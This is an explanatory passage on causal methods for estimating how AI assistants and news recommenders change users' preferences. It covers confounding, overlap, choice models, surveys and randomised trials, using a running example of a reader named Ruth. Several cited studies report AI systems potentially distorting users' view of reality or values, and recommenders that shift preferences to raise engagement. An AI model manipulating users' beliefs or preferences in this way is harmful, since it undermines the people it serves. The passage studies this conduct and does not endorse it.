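An assistant raises a problem that a feed doesn't, because users write much of its input. Suppose Ruth's brother sends her a political column and she asks the assistant about it. If the assistant sometimes gives different answers to the same question after the same conversation, an analyst can compare the effects of those answers. But the column prompted Ruth's question and may also have changed her mind, and the log contains her question but not the column. A comparison between people who discuss politics with the assistant and people who don't is therefore confounded, even if the company keeps every word of their conversations with it.

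Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, find the same flaw in the data developers use to learn which answers people like. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like detailed answers, while ordinary users ask simpler questions. An analyst who ignores expertise could conclude that jargon makes answers better for everyone.

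*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest log study of how an assistant may distort a user's view of reality, lead them to make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The most common severe form was the potential for a distorted view of reality, which was found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, because researchers can seldom tell from a single transcript what the user really values or went on to do.

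Sharma and colleagues also sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the warning signs became more common over that period. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models. But more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, and the new models may have changed who used it. They don't attribute the rise to any single cause. They also don't estimate what any user would have believed or valued without the assistant, and couldn't have done so from their data.

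#### Personalisation leaves little to compare

Keeping every input deals with confounding but makes overlap harder to satisfy. If the app follows a fixed rule and the analyst has every input to it, the analyst can predict each recommendation perfectly, and readers with the same record always get the same treatment. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, describe this tension for observational studies in general. They explain that measuring more about people makes ignorability more plausible but overlap less so.

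An analyst can test whether every reader had a reasonable chance of each treatment by checking how accurately a program can tell from the readers' records who got which. If every reader has at least a probability $\eta$ of each treatment, no program's accuracy can exceed $1 - \eta$. In the example with curious and settled readers, $\eta$ is 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. If a program reaches 99.9% on the real logs, then some readers had at most a one in a thousand chance of being treated differently. An analyst who reweights the data to correct for this has to count each rare exception as a thousand people, so a few unusual readers can determine the result.

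With no overlap, the average effect is only partially identified. If the app recommends commentary to every curious reader and to no settled reader, the logs only narrow the effect to between −0.30 and +0.70.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns of a "philosophic difficulty" in even thinking about the other potential outcome for someone whose treatment was certain. This seems less serious for an app, since an engineer could turn off Ruth's recommendations tomorrow. There is still a practical difficulty, because the logs include no reader like her whose recommendations were turned off.

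#### People leave, and nobody in the logs went without

The log has no December preference for readers who quit the app before December. Suppose that, as before, half of the settled readers who get recommendations come to prefer commentary, and that half of the others get fed up and leave. Two-thirds of those who remain then prefer commentary. If nobody leaves the group without recommendations, the logs show that 0.67 of settled readers prefer commentary with recommendations and 0.30 without. That is a gap of 0.37, while the true effect is 0.20.

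*Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives an extreme medical example, in which a treatment kills every high-risk patient early on and does nothing for anyone else. The treated patients who survive are then healthier on average than the untreated ones, although the treatment has helped nobody. To correct for people leaving, the analyst has to extend the ignorability condition to departures. *gfoRmula* (2019), a paper on g-formula software, says that the extended condition should hold in an experiment that, given each person's history, randomises both treatment and dropout. People who quit a news app because they are sick of columnists haven't dropped out at random, and the log may not record how sick of columnists they were.

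The logs may also lack examples of the baseline, a year without recommended commentary. Suppose the app makes a new decision each month, and a curious reader has a 20% chance of a month without recommended commentary. A reader who stays curious has about a 4 in a billion chance of twelve such months in a row. Overlap holds at every step, but probably no reader in the logs has gone the whole year without recommended commentary. The analyst can estimate the effect of such a year by combining months from different readers, but only by assuming that a reader's current state contains everything from the past that still matters.

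If the product has no version without AI, the probability that a user gets one is zero, and the logs can't be used to reconstruct months without AI. People who never installed the app can't fill this gap, because they aren't in its logs and their reasons for not installing it may make them different from users.

### Using shocks in place of randomisation

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, take on the overlap problem directly. They suppose that a platform may choose its actions by a fixed rule with no randomness, and that an outside auditor can watch but not intervene. In their main example, $x_t$ includes how many hours of each kind of video a person watches in week $t$, and $u_t$ is how many videos of each kind the platform recommends:

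$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

What people watch each week depends on what they watched the previous week, the previous week's recommendations, and outside events $\xi_t$, such as a news story or a new trend. The platform's recommendations each week depend on that week's viewing and the previous week's recommendations. The auditor wants to know how setting the previous week's recommendations to one value instead of another would change average viewing.

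Suppose two people watched the same amount of commentary last week, but one of them had watched far more the week before because of a political scandal. The platform carries over part of its earlier recommendations, so it still recommends more commentary to that person. The auditor can then compare two people with the same recent viewing and different recommendations, even though the platform did not assign recommendations at random. On average, the difference in what they watch next is the effect of the recommendations.

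Cheng and colleagues prove that this works if outside events disturb viewing in each of the two preceding weeks. One shock isn't enough in general, because a fixed rule could then leave the auditor with only one recommendation to observe for each level of viewing. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough, provided that the auditor has a longer record of each person. The main result depends on several assumptions:

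- Only the previous week matters. Anything older has to act through last week's viewing or recommendations.
- The influences on viewing add together, and the functions stay the same from week to week.
- The outside events are independent from one week to the next, and they are varied enough to push viewing to any level.
- The platform responds to viewing so fully that changes in viewing could produce any recommendation.

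An auditor who knows how the platform works can check the last of these assumptions. The first and third are harder to accept when preferences are changing. If the scandal gave someone a lasting interest in politics that last week's viewing didn't reveal, the comparison will attribute the scandal's effect to the recommendations. An election campaign lasts for months, so its effects in one week are not independent of its effects in the next.

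Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated platform with 2,000 users, estimating the average rating one user would give after a recommendation on a particular topic. When the recommender kept learning, their estimate was 4.74 out of 5, and the true value was about 4.76. They adjusted for only one previous rating, which risked some bias because the simulated users' ratings depended on their last three recommendations. When they adjusted for three previous ratings, they couldn't make the estimate because even 751 rounds of data left some combinations of ratings and recommendations with no observations.

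In that simulation, each user has a fixed preference for each topic, and a topic's rating rises by about a point if the user was recently recommended items on it. The method can therefore detect a real effect of the recommender on ratings even when nobody's underlying preferences change. The video example has the same limitation, because its outcome is hours watched, and natural variation in preferences is part of $\xi_t$, which the model assumes is independent of the platform's recommendations.

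When a platform changes what people view, their tastes may have changed, or the platform may only have put something else at the top of the screen. If Ruth reads more columns while the app recommends them and stops as soon as the recommendations do, the app has changed what she reads but perhaps not what she wants. The app could also change what she wants without changing how much she reads, for example if she used to read columns out of habit and now looks forward to them. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices.

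## Inferring preferences from behaviour with a model of the person

Ruth opened more columns in December than in January. To tell whether she also wanted them more, the analyst needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links a person's hidden preferences to their choices. Estimating what she would have wanted after a year with the list also requires a rule for how preferences change with what people see. Together the two rules make a model of the person, which the analyst can run under any baseline policy, even one that no reader in the logs experienced.

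Economists build models like this when there is no historical comparison to use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little for past sales to show what a lower one would do. A team of economists instead inferred what drivers value from the choices they made under the high tax, then computed what would happen at other rates. To do this, they had to make an assumption about how drivers choose, and also assume that drivers would want the same things after a tax cut. An analyst studying preference change can't make the second assumption, that a person would want the same things with or without the AI assistant.

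### Stronger preferences or steadier choices

Suppose the app shows Ruth a column next to a news report, and let $d$ be how much more she values the column. Under the most common choice model, the *logit*, the probability that she opens the column is

$$P(\text{column}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

Here $\beta$ is her *choice consistency*. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random, and as it grows, she more reliably picks the item she values more. Rawat and Rust show how this formula can arise even if people never make mistakes. In that case, Ruth always opens the item that is best for her at that moment, but its value includes passing influences that the analyst can't see, such as her mood. If those influences follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, her choices look random to the analyst and fit the logit exactly. A low $\beta$ then means the unseen influences are large, rather than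 that Ruth is careless.

Suppose she opened the column 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in December. Under the logit, $\beta d$ was 1 in January and 2 in December. Her preference for columns may have doubled in strength, or she may have the same preference and choose twice as consistently. Her choices determine only the product $\beta d$, so observing more of them cannot show which explanation is right.

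Consistency could well change over a year with an assistant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning from biased human feedback, reviews earlier work in which consistency varies with a person's expertise and with the kind of feedback they give. Ruth knows more about politics by December, and she knows from the assistant's summaries what is in each piece before she opens it.

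If the summaries made her choices steadier, she would have kept opening the column 73% of the time with the list. If the assistant strengthened her preference, she would also have stayed at 73% with the list, but she would now keep opening columns 88% of the time after the company removed the summaries. If the election strengthened her preference, she would have reached 88% with the list too.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that even when the logit is correct and nothing confounds the data, choices between two items identify only the difference in their values. Suppose that with $\beta = 1$ Ruth valued columns at 3 and reports at 2 in January, but by December was so tired of the news that she valued them at 1 and 0. She would open the column 73% of the time in both months.

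Letting her choose neither item helps a little. If reading nothing is worth 0 to her, she would read nothing 3.5% of the time in January and 21% in December. But the figures would be the same if she still liked the news as much as she did in January and had found something else to do in the evenings that was worth 2. The analyst can conclude that she became disillusioned with the news only by assuming that the value of doing something else stayed the same.

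### Simulating the year with a trained network

The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues treats the user's state as hidden. This state includes the user's preferences at step $t$, written $\theta_t$. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items called a *slate*, $m_t$, and the user picks one item, $x_t$. The slate also changes the user's state, by a rule the analyst doesn't know. However, the analyst assumes a known choice model, which gives the probability of each pick given the user's preferences.

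A neural network takes a user's slates and choices up to step $t$ and produces a probability distribution over the preferences the user might have next. The choice model turns that distribution into a forecast of what the user will pick from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid m_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_{t+1} \mid \theta, m_{t+1})\; P(\theta_{t+1} = \theta \mid m_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Training compares the forecast with the item the user picked and adjusts the network to make that item more likely, so it doesn't require observing preferences. Because every forecast passes through the choice model, the network can predict choices well only by producing preferences that would lead to those choices under that model.

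The analyst can then simulate Ruth's future under a new policy:

1. Give the network her record so far, and get a distribution over her next preferences.
2. Let the new policy choose a slate.
3. Draw one item at random from the forecast of what she would pick.
4. Add the slate and the item to her record, and repeat until the date of interest.

Averaging many such runs gives a distribution over her preferences at each date. The method works only if the network can handle histories that the new policy creates and the old one may never have produced. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that it can if the logs come from many different policies, which is the overlap requirement again.

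This procedure starts from today. To estimate the counterfactual trajectory from Ruth's first day, Carroll and colleagues add two networks. The first estimates a user's starting preferences from their later slates and choices, and is trained to predict the user's first choice from everything that came after it. The second takes those estimated preferences and learns to reproduce the user's actual history. To simulate Ruth's year with the list, the analyst gives the second network her estimated January preferences and runs the four steps from the first day, with the list choosing the slates.

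The logs contain no counterfactual histories to train on, so the second network learns only from what people did under the old policies. It also receives only Ruth's starting preferences, so the simulation would leave out a belief she held in January that columnists are usually wrong, even if that belief affects how her preferences develop.

### How well it worked on simulated people

Nobody knows a real person's preferences well enough to check these estimates, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to that of their preference. The rule for preference change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences they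 expect to be able to satisfy. The simulated users expect future slates to look like whatever was most common in the last one.

Carroll and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the best possible estimates for an analyst who knows exactly how users' preferences change. The network had to learn this from users' choices, but it predicted their next preferences about as well. It also reproduced how the preferences of 1,000 users would spread out under random recommendations, a policy absent from its training data.

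None of the logged histories came from the random baseline policy itself, but half came from a recommender that showed the baseline's slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all logged steps were steps under the baseline. Ruth's analyst probably wouldn't have logs with so much baseline data.

The estimates of what particular users would have preferred from the start were somewhat worse, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated starting preferences and to the change of policy. A later table in the paper suggests how much such errors can matter. It gives the return under baseline preferences, with engagement as the reward and random recommendations as the baseline. For a recommender trained only to maximise long-run engagement, the return was −1.09 when calculated exactly and 2.05 when estimated with the learned model. For one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences,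 the figures were 4.57 and 3.88. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated the gap between them as 1.83 instead of 5.66.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with a wrong choice model, giving it incorrect values for how consistently users choose in different parts of the circle. The preference estimates stayed close to the benchmark but got worse as the errors grew. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, so the researchers suggest that analysts could use this accuracy to look for a better one.

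This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The users still followed a logit, and only the consistency values were wrong. The simulation also represents every preference as a direction of the same fixed length, so a user's preference can turn towards columns but can't get stronger. The ambiguity between stronger preferences and steadier choices therefore hardly arises. The paper acknowledges that several distributions of preferences could produce exactly the same choices, and reports that this caused no problems in the experiments. With real readers, the analyst couldn't detect such a problem, because all of those distributions would predict the choices equally well.

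### Why the data can't supply the choice model

Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming a choice model is "almost a necessity". They say the standard algorithm for learning both how a hidden state changes and how it produces what we observe only works if we know how many dimensions the state has and if the state changes linearly. Neither condition is realistic for a person. They add that earlier work on preference shifts assumed even more, because it specified the whole rule by which preferences change.

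A better algorithm might overcome that practical objection, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make an argument that holds for any algorithm. They split a person into a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A choice model is a kind of planner. They suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

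Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores it and does what the person does. Ruth may like columns and choose well, dislike columns and reliably choose what she dislikes most, or want nothing and open columns as a reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of Ruth's behaviour doesn't tell us what she prefers. If we take any sensible account of Ruth and reverse both her preferences and the way she acts on them, the new account predicts the same behaviour and takes almost no more description. An account in which she wants nothing is among the simplest, because it only has to describe her behaviour, while a sensible account also has to describe all her biases. To rule out the strange accounts, we need an assumption about what people are like, which Armstrong and Mindermann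 call a *normative assumption*. They point out that humans constantly judge what other people want, and often agree, so humans must share assumptions of this kind.

Models that assume people choose roughly what they want can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a route recommender only has to give people better routes, while the analyst of the news app needs to know the preferences themselves. Nobody seriously thinks that Ruth hates columns and opens them out of perversity, but some of the other rival accounts of her behaviour are believable.

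### A user who misperceives what happens

One believable account is that Ruth has a distorted impression of what she reads. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only a person's choices can't always detect this. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. After each choice, the user updates their beliefs about that option and then chooses again. A biased user registers a real success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ therefore seems to the user to succeed at the rate

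$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

Suppose Ruth is choosing between two columnists, Adams and Baker, and a success is a column that was worth her time. She recognises a good column 90% of the time and mistakes a bad one for a good one 30% of the time, so $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.3$. If half of Adams's columns are good, she will think that 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of them are. If 80% of Baker's are good, she will think that 78% are. An unbiased reader would form the same estimates in a world where 60% of Adams's columns and 78% of Baker's really are good.

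| | Biased reader | Unbiased reader |
|---|---|---|
| Adams's columns that are good | 50% | 60% |
| Adams's columns that seem good | 60% | 60% |
| Baker's columns that are good | 80% | 78% |
| Baker's columns that seem good | 78% | 78% |

The proof goes one choice at a time. Both readers start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of opening Adams first. Whichever columnist they open, the column has the same chance of seeming good to each of them. If they have had the same impressions so far, they will have the same beliefs, so they will have the same chance of opening Adams next. The same reasoning applies to every later choice, so the two readers produce the same distribution of behaviour.

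Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. With 10,000 histories of each type and up to 800 choices in each, the programs they trained to pick out the biased users were right 50% of the time. The result was the same when the bias was severe enough to reverse the order of the options. For instance, if $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, Adams seems good 55% of the time and Baker only 40%, so the reader will come to favour the worse columnist.

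This matters for the counterfactual trajectory because the assistant could be causing the distortion. Suppose its flattering summaries make weak columns seem better than they are. With the list, the biased reader would see that only half of Adams's columns are worth reading, and would probably drop Adams sooner. The unbiased reader would carry on as before. The assistant therefore affects the two readers differently, even though their logs are the same.

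The theorem covers only a fixed bias, which doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against their existing views. They show that an observer can detect it by deliberately making a user's choices fail. An observer who knew how good the columns really were could also tell the two readers apart.

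Ruth might instead have had accurate impressions all along. If she always liked sharp writing, and took six months to find out that columns have more of it, her choices would change but her underlying preferences would not. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. In their models, the person's choices improve with experience. The researchers prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. So the analyst has to make assumptions about both how Ruth learns and how she chooses.

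### Habits and lasting differences

Readers who open a column one week are more likely to open one the next. This could be because reading columns creates a taste for them, or because some people liked columns all along. Economists have worked on distinguishing these explanations since the early 1980s, when James Heckman set out the problem. If reading creates the taste, an assistant that recommends columns changes what people want; otherwise, it may only be finding people who already liked them.

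Suppose tastes are fixed, with half of all readers opening a column in 80% of weeks and the other half in 20%. Among readers who opened one this week, 80% belong to the keener half, so 68% of them will open one next week, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

Now suppose readers are all alike but form habits. In the first week, each has a 50% chance of opening a column. After that, the chance is 68% if they opened one the week before and 32% if they didn't. Two weeks of logs would look the same as with fixed tastes. But if the app had hidden all columns in the first week, 50% of readers with fixed tastes would have opened one in the second week, compared with 32% of readers who form habits.

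Longer logs can separate these two versions only if the analyst limits the forms that a habit can take. Among readers who had opened columns two weeks running, 76% would open another in the third week if their tastes were fixed, compared with 68% if they were acting on habit. But habits may get stronger with repetition, and two weeks in a row may raise the chance to 76%. However long the logs are, a habit in which each week's chance depends on everything the reader has done before can match fixed tastes exactly.

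Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They modelled the daily choices of about two million American users among some 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In their logit model, the value of a title to a user is the match between the title and the user's current preferences, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently Netflix displays it, but is the same for every user.

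Their model computes a user's current preferences from what that user has watched before, with no separate term for what the person was like to begin with. A history full of crime dramas could be evidence of a long-standing taste for them or the cause of a new one, and the model would represent both cases the same way. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in "decoupling these two channels".

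Zielnicki and colleagues use data from Netflix, whose recommender includes some random exploration that ordinary logs may lack. Two similar users can therefore get different recommendations by chance and go on to watch different things. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that this lets them estimate how past viewing affects later choices, but their argument depends on their having accounted for everything else that influenced the recommendations.

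They also checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of some kinds of titles and fewer of others. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what people did. This is good evidence that the model captures how viewers substitute one title for another, but it doesn't show whether their tastes had changed.

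Habit also complicates the choice model, which treats preferences as the cause of choices. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that behaviour also influences preferences and often comes before them. Ruth may have opened her first twenty columns because they were at the top of the screen, and begun to like them afterwards. A choice model that leaves out screen position would infer that she liked them from the start, and so would miss a change that the assistant caused.

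### Asking people instead

Surveying Ruth in January and December about how much she wants to read commentary would solve some of the problems above. She could say, for example, that she was tired of the news altogether, which her choices between columns and reports would never reveal. Commercial logs seldom contain many such survey answers. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have largely abandoned systems based on users' ratings because these predict behaviour less well, but the best predictor of behaviour isn't necessarily the best measure of what people want.

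People's answers have their own flaws. Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their values. If the wording and order are the same both times, some of these effects may cancel out.

A change in how Ruth understands the scale would not cancel out. Suppose the survey asks for a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the keenest reader of commentary she can imagine. In January she wants to read four columns a week and imagines that the keenest reader wants ten, so she answers 4. The assistant then leads her to comment sections full of people who read twenty. By December she wants eight columns a week, twice as many as in January, but she still answers 4.

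Comparing her with readers who had the list wouldn't fix this. They never saw those comment sections, so a reader with the list who still wants four columns a week would also answer 4. The survey would show no difference between the two, even though one wants twice as many columns as the other.

The analyst can check for this by asking Ruth to place an imaginary reader on the same scale both times. If she rates a reader who wants six columns a week at 6 in January and 3 in December, her scale has stretched by a factor of two, and the analyst can correct Ruth's own answer to match. This assumes she uses the same scale for herself as for the imaginary reader, which is another assumption about her psychology, though a milder one than the logit. Concrete questions, such as how many columns she would like to read in a week, rely less on the scale but can still be hard to answer accurately.

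Asking readers what they thought of the columns doesn't help identify the misperceiving reader. The proof by Biechy and colleagues covers what each reader thinks happened as well as what each reader does, so if a survey asked after every column whether it had been worth reading, the biased and unbiased readers would give the same pattern of answers. To tell them apart, the analyst would need a measure of the columns' quality that didn't depend on the reader's impression.

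### Language models as simulated users

The networks that Carroll and colleagues trained are already simulated users, because they generate choices that a person might have made. An analyst could also give a large language model a description of Ruth in January and a year of headlines from the list, then ask it to answer the December survey as Ruth. The analyst could repeat this for thousands of readers at little cost.

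A language model might do this well, since it has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people like and why they changed their minds. But judging it by how well it reproduces past choices has the same problem as before. Two simulations of Ruth could match everything she did with the assistant, one in which she had formed a habit and one in which she had always liked columns, but predict different choices for the year with the list. The analyst can't tell from the language model's training which simulation is right. People who already used recommenders also wrote much of the recent text it learned from, so its simulation of an ordinary reader may include some of the influence that the analyst wants to remove.

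A simulated user may also have distortions of its own. Biechy and colleagues ran experiments with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether their theoretical results carried over, and report that language models have limitations resembling self-confirming bias. People have such biases too, but a model would simulate Ruth accurately only if its bias were of the same kind and strength as hers, and her choices alone may not reveal what her bias is.

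The analyst can at least test the simulated readers against real ones. If the company gives the baseline list to some randomly chosen readers and surveys them in December, the analyst can check whether the simulation predicted their answers.

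## What a randomised experiment settles

Logs can omit common causes, and models of the person depend on assumptions about psychology. A randomised experiment deals with the omitted causes by assigning the assistant at random. Suppose the company takes 10,000 people who have just installed the news app and tosses a coin for each. About half get the assistant, which recommends commentary, and the rest get a plain list. A year later the company asks them all whether they prefer commentary. Of the readers with recommendations, 60% do, compared with 40% of those with the list.

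The coin removes confounding because nothing about a reader affects how it lands. In the structural causal model, it replaces $f_A$, the function through which keenness on politics influenced who got the assistant. Both potential outcomes are then independent of the treatment:

$$\big(Y(0), Y(1)\big) \perp A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E[Y \mid A = 1] = E[Y(1)] \quad \text{and} \quad E[Y \mid A = 0] = E[Y(0)]$$

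The two groups have about the same share of keen readers, of people whose brothers forward them columns, and of people with traits that nobody thought to record. They also live through the same election. Chance leaves small differences between the groups, and the margin of error, here about 2 points either way, allows for them. So the assistant raised the share of readers who prefer commentary by 20 points, give or take 2. (This assumes that readers don't influence one another. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, propose a method for platforms where they do, and where some of the accounts are secretly AI.)

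### What the 20 points cover

The experiment identifies the average outcome under each treatment. If the company surveys readers every month, it also identifies the average path under each treatment, and if the surveys follow the same people, it identifies the distribution of trajectories in each group. The analyst needs no theory of how people choose or change. But these group-level results don't determine how many individual readers the assistant changed.

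The analyst can also compare averages within subgroups, as long as they are defined by something the company recorded before the coin toss. Suppose half the readers were keen on politics at the start. Among these keen readers, 75% of those given recommendations prefer commentary, compared with 65% of those given the list. Among the other readers, the figures are 45% and 15%. The effect is therefore 30 percentage points for the other readers but only 10 for readers like Ruth, who was keen.

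This doesn't work for subgroups that form after the coin toss, such as people who open the app every day. The daily readers might be mostly people who enjoy columns in the group with recommendations, but mostly people who want the headlines in the group with the list. Comparing these daily readers across the two groups would bring back the confounding that the coin toss removed.

These results all concern the outcome as the company measured it. If the company had counted clicks instead of asking a question, the experiment would show that the assistant made people open more columns. It wouldn't show whether they did so because they wanted columns more, chose more consistently, or clicked on what was at the top of the screen. The company could rule out the last explanation by giving both groups the same plain list for a final week and counting what they open. Those counts still wouldn't distinguish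 stronger preferences from more consistent choices. Random assignment also doesn't stop the assistant from changing how people use a survey's answer scale.

### Access, policies and single actions

Randomising access to the assistant, as in this trial, comes closest to showing what people would want without it. An experimenter can also give everyone an AI and randomise how it behaves. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a design between these two. It randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed response to the same dilemma. Talking to a chatbot temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. But the fixed response was also AI-written, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation and would miss any shift that reading AI text caused in both groups.

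Some experimenters vary the strength of a single trait in the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and measured people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. The resulting dose-response curve would help a designer decide how warm to make an assistant. But people at a dose of zero are still talking to an AI, so the curve doesn't show what their preferences would have been without one.

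The finest-grained option is to randomise single actions, many times for the same person. Health-app researchers do this in *micro-randomised trials*, in which the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each decision point. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effect of a brief departure from the usual pattern, such as sending a prompt now and no prompts at the next $m$ decision points.

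These trials usually test short-term responses, although their designers want lasting change. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) developed a way to estimate how an action at one moment affects an outcome measured much later, and found that prompts early in a study had a stronger long-term effect than later ones. If recommendations work similarly, a column in Ruth's first week could matter more than one in November, and an average over the year would not show the difference.

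### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger trials of repeated chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

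The experiment can show how the effects of the nine conditions differ. For example, people spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice version and 4.4 with the text version. The experiment assigned people to versions at random, so the difference is an effect of the version they used.

The experiment can't show what the month would have been like without a chatbot. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot. The experiment also didn't randomise how long people talked beyond the five-minute minimum. People who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, but people who were becoming lonelier may have wanted to talk longer.

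That problem also affects some of the comparisons between conditions. Fang and colleagues report that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after controlling for time spent. But the voices made people talk for longer, so someone who spent six minutes a day on text was unusually talkative for that group, while someone who spent six minutes with the expressive voice was typical. Comparing them has the same flaw as comparing readers who were in the same state in July, after six months of different recommendations. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, without this adjustment, would have kept the protection of random assignment.

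The researchers also first measured dependence and compulsive use after participants had already used the chatbot for a week, so the baseline included any change during that week. Nearly half the participants had been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week before the study.

None of these four outcomes is a preference in the sense that Ruth's preference for commentary is. A 28-day trial with the same kinds of voices and topics came closer to measuring one. In that trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people before and after whether they would take personal issues to an AI, and whether they would take them to a human. It concluded that emotional support from AI shifts these preferences even when people haven't chosen it. But assignment only loosely controlled what people talked about. About 43% of the conversations in the personal group were about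 emotional support, compared with about 10% in the group that could discuss anything. The effect of being in the personal group is therefore the effect of a mix of conversations, most of which weren't about emotional support.

### When the reader and the app both learn

A month may also be too short, because people respond differently to something while it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but the difference between the two versions of the page shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people clicked again because the button no longer did what they expected, and may have tried the one next to it to see whether that worked. An effect can also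 grow as people get used to a product and find more uses for it.

Experimenters can measure how much users change with experience by adding a group that starts late. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a design in which one group gets the new feature from the beginning and another gets it only in the second period. Both groups then have the feature and differ only in how long they have had it, so any difference in their behaviour must come from experience with it.

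With a personalised system, that comparison mixes changes in the person with changes in the system. By July, Ruth has had six months to develop a taste for columns, while the app has been learning which ones she will open. In *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (2023), Munro and colleagues showed that a standard experiment for measuring user learning gives a biased answer when the system personalises. They proposed designs that also intervene on the personalisation.

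Suppose the app builds a profile of each reader from their responses to its recommendations, so people who have had only the list still have their January profiles. In July, the company gives everyone recommendations and counts how many columns they open per week:

| | App uses a January profile | App uses a profile from six months of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reader spent six months with the list | 2.0 | 3.0 |
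| Reader spent six months with recommendations | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The late-start design compares 4.0 with 2.0 and finds a difference of two columns a week. A simple A/B test, which gives one group the feature and the other group nothing new, can't divide up that difference either, because it never varies the reader's experience and the app's profile separately. Three further comparisons can:

- To measure the change in the readers, the company makes the app use January profiles for everyone. Experienced readers open 2.5 columns and new ones open 2.0, so the change in readers accounts for 0.5.
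- To measure what the app has learned, the company gives some experienced readers their January profiles and lets others keep their current ones. The difference is 1.5.
- To find out whether the new profile would work as well on people who haven't changed, the company lends late starters the profiles of experienced readers who looked similar in January. They open 3.0 columns instead of 2.0. The profile is therefore worth 1.0 to someone who hasn't changed and 1.5 to someone who has.

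The last comparison is the hardest to carry out, because a borrowed profile will never fit perfectly.

An auditor needs to separate these effects if the outcome is clicks, because better targeting can look like a change in taste. If the outcome is a good survey of preferences in December, the auditor wants the total effect, because an app that learns which columns will persuade Ruth and then shows them to her has caused the resulting change in her preferences.

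### Small experiments in ordinary use

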